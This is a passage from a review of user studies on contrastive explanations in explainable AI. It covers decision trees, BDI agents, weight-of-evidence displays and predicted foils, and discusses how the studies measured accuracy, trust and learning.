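None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The contrastive trees were never significantly faster to use or perceived as significantly easier, even when they were half the size of the complete ones. Referring to Alice seems to add difficulty, which a smaller tree can offset, but here the smaller size gave no significant net benefit. Narayanan and colleagues think contrastive trees might do better against complete trees too large to understand, but they did not test this.

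The study has only indirect implications for saliency maps. The trees described what the agent would do, so participants could look up the answer without knowing the agent's reasons. They also had to remember the foil and work out what Alice would do. A contrastive saliency map has already subtracted the foil's score, so the reader does not have to work out what anyone else would do.

### Preference and trust

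van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, asked 82 people which explanations they preferred. The agent had to cross a grid containing a forest, traps and a monster. Some explanations listed all the expected consequences of its behaviour, while others listed only those that differed from the second-best action or route. Participants saw the explanations in pairs, chose the one that helped them more, and then said which properties had influenced their choice.

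Participants in van der Waa and colleagues' study preferred explanations of the agent's whole strategy and explanations with ample information. The study does not report separately whether they preferred the contrastive versions. The preference for ample information does not fit well with the argument that contrastive explanations are better because they are shorter. However, the agent's next step was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so a short explanation of it may have seemed trivial.

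*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares the two kinds of explanation more directly. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents choose actions from a tree of goals and plans, so a program can explain an action by listing the relevant goals, beliefs and preferences. Adding a foil filters this list.

For example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts:

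- It wants coffee from the kitchen.
- It has its own card.
- A colleague's card is available.
- Ann, who has a coffee machine in her office, is out.
- It prefers using its own card to borrowing one.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

Explaining why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's takes only two parts of the full explanation, that it has its own card and that it prefers to use it. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once full explanations exceeded ten parts.

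Winikoff then showed people three decisions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. Participants received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. At the end, everyone compared full and contrastive explanations of all six decisions.

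People preferred the contrastive explanation for two decisions and the full one for two others, with no significant preference for the remaining two. The group given full explanations and the group given contrastive ones also rated them similarly for quality and level of detail.

People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (*p* = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (*p* = 0.042). People with contrastive explanations also felt that they understood the system better for one of the six decisions, and were more confident that it had acted correctly for two of the six. With six tests of each kind, some of these weaker results could be due to chance.

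The group without explanations had median trust scores of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, which did not differ significantly from those of either other group. For two decisions, this group was also more confident that the system had acted correctly than the group given full explanations was. The advantage of contrastive explanations may therefore come partly from full explanations lowering people's confidence.

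The study also measured only what people felt about the systems. Winikoff points out that the systems were trustworthy, so greater trust was appropriate. An explanation that increased trust in a faulty system would do harm, and no task tested whether participants could tell a faulty system from a trustworthy one.

### Evidence for and against each option

A program can show the evidence about every option and let the user decide, instead of recommending one option and explaining it. Miller proposes this under the name "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the program shows the evidence for and against it, possibly in comparison with another hypothesis.

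Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this approach with a measure called *weight of evidence*. For a feature *x* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)].

If 60% of expensive houses have a fireplace but only 20% of other houses do, a fireplace has a weight of log 3, or about +1.1, for "expensive". A negative weight is evidence against the hypothesis. The weight is also the change in the log odds of the hypothesis when someone learns about the feature. The measure is contrastive by definition because it compares each hypothesis with all the others together.

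The same kind of display is possible for the coin game if its scores are logits. Each entry in the table below is the change in an action's log odds against the other two actions when the feature is added to the rest of the state.

| Feature | Left | Right | Stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin on the left | +3.0 | −2.4 | −1.8 |
| Full health | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enemy on the right | +3.7 | −4.0 | +2.0 |
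| Coin on the right | −1.3 | +5.0 | −0.1 |

The enemy counts in favour of Left and Stay and strongly against Right, so a reader can see that it is mainly an obstacle to going right. The single map for Left over Right does not show this.

In Le and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether a house had a low, medium or high price from six features, such as its age, location and number of fireplaces. There were three groups:

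| Group | Model's recommendation | Weights of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | Shown | For the recommended price |
| Explanation only | Hidden | For the price the model would have recommended |
| Evidence for every option | Hidden | For all three prices |

Participants divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers scored these judgments with a measure that rewards people for being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong.

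People who saw evidence about every option made more accurate decisions than the other two groups. They were less likely than people given recommendations to follow the model when it was wrong, but slightly more likely to go against it when it was right. In their written comments, they referred more to the evidence than to their own background knowledge.

This is some of the best evidence that showing both sides helps people make decisions, but the experiment changed more than one thing. Unlike the recommendation group, the people who saw all the evidence had no recommendation to follow. The explanation-only group had no recommendation either, but it saw evidence about a price without being told which price, which makes the evidence hard to use. A fairer comparison would hide the recommendation, show people the evidence about one option, and tell them which option it was.

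The experiment also used a simpler model than those most saliency methods are used to explain. Le and colleagues chose a classifier that treats the features as independent, so the weights do not depend on how a method divides joint effects. Attributions for an agent's network may depend on this.

### Learning from a contrast with one's own answer

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether contrastive explanations improve people's own skills. In an online experiment, 628 participants chose suitable exercises for others with help from a program. The program's contrastive explanations compared its recommendation with a *predicted foil*, the answer a person would probably have given.

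The program builds each explanation in four steps:

1. One model chooses the recommendation.
2. A second model predicts how an average person would answer.
3. The program finds the respects in which the two answers differ.
4. A language model turns these differences into text and adds relevant common knowledge.

The experiment compared five conditions: no AI, an ordinary explanation that listed all the reasons for the recommendation, and three kinds of contrastive explanation. Their foils were the predicted answer, a random answer, and the answer the participant had entered before seeing the recommendation.

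People's ability to make these decisions on their own improved significantly more with the predicted foil than with ordinary explanations. Their decisions with the program's help were no less accurate. This is stronger support for contrastive explanations than higher ratings or greater trust would be, because people had to use what they had learned. But the experiment measured only short-term learning, and Buçinca and colleagues say it is unclear whether the benefit lasts.

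A gain in skill also doesn't show that people understood the model. The language model added knowledge about exercise that may have played no part in the recommendation, so its explanation can teach people the task well and still have low fidelity. A saliency map has to be judged on fidelity, because its purpose is to show what the model computed.

### Why the results differ

The results may be mixed partly because the foil in the explanation sometimes differs from the one the person has in mind. Winikoff suspects this happened with one of the pancake decisions, where people preferred the full explanation. The contrastive version explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment would have wanted to know that.

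Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gives only modest support to this idea. People learned more with predicted foils than with random ones, but the difference was only marginally significant. Using a participant's actual answer as the foil should have solved the problem, but it improved neither decisions nor learning compared with the predicted foil. People also felt less competent and less autonomous when they had to answer first. Because answering first also delayed the explanation, the delay could have offset a benefit from the better foil.

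Keeping a foil in mind could also take enough effort to cancel the benefit. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their results, and it would explain why people were slower with contrastive trees even when the trees were the same size. Their data offer little direct support for it. When tested halfway through, 98% of participants could recall Alice's rule. A further test, of "contrast reference impact", found no significant effect (*p* = 0.60). The label suggests that this test compared questions that required Alice's rule with those that did not. If so, having to apply the rule made little difference. People may instead have found trees with two kinds of ending harder to read.

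Contrastive explanations should help most when the task requires a comparison. Predicting a move from a complete tree didn't require one, because people only had to follow one branch to its end. In a study by Amitai and Amir, which Narayanan and colleagues cite, people had to choose the better of two agents. A summary of where the agents disagreed helped them more than a separate summary of each agent. Winikoff cites a similar result from Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding of the car, but helped them judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss, which involves comparing what happened with what should have happened.

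The type of task can't fully explain these results, since Yin and Neubig's students had to choose between the same two words that the contrastive map compared, and their accuracy hardly improved. The maps showed how much each word in the sentence mattered, but the students had to work out why. The explanations in the exercise study put the relevant differences into words, and the experiential explanations identified the danger.

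These experiments also often fail to separate the effect of contrast from the effect of length. Contrastive explanations are usually shorter, so people may do better with them only because they have less to read. In Winikoff's study, for example, the contrastive group saw a foil but also fewer reasons. A third group with an equally short list of reasons and no foil would have shown whether the foil or the shorter list mattered.
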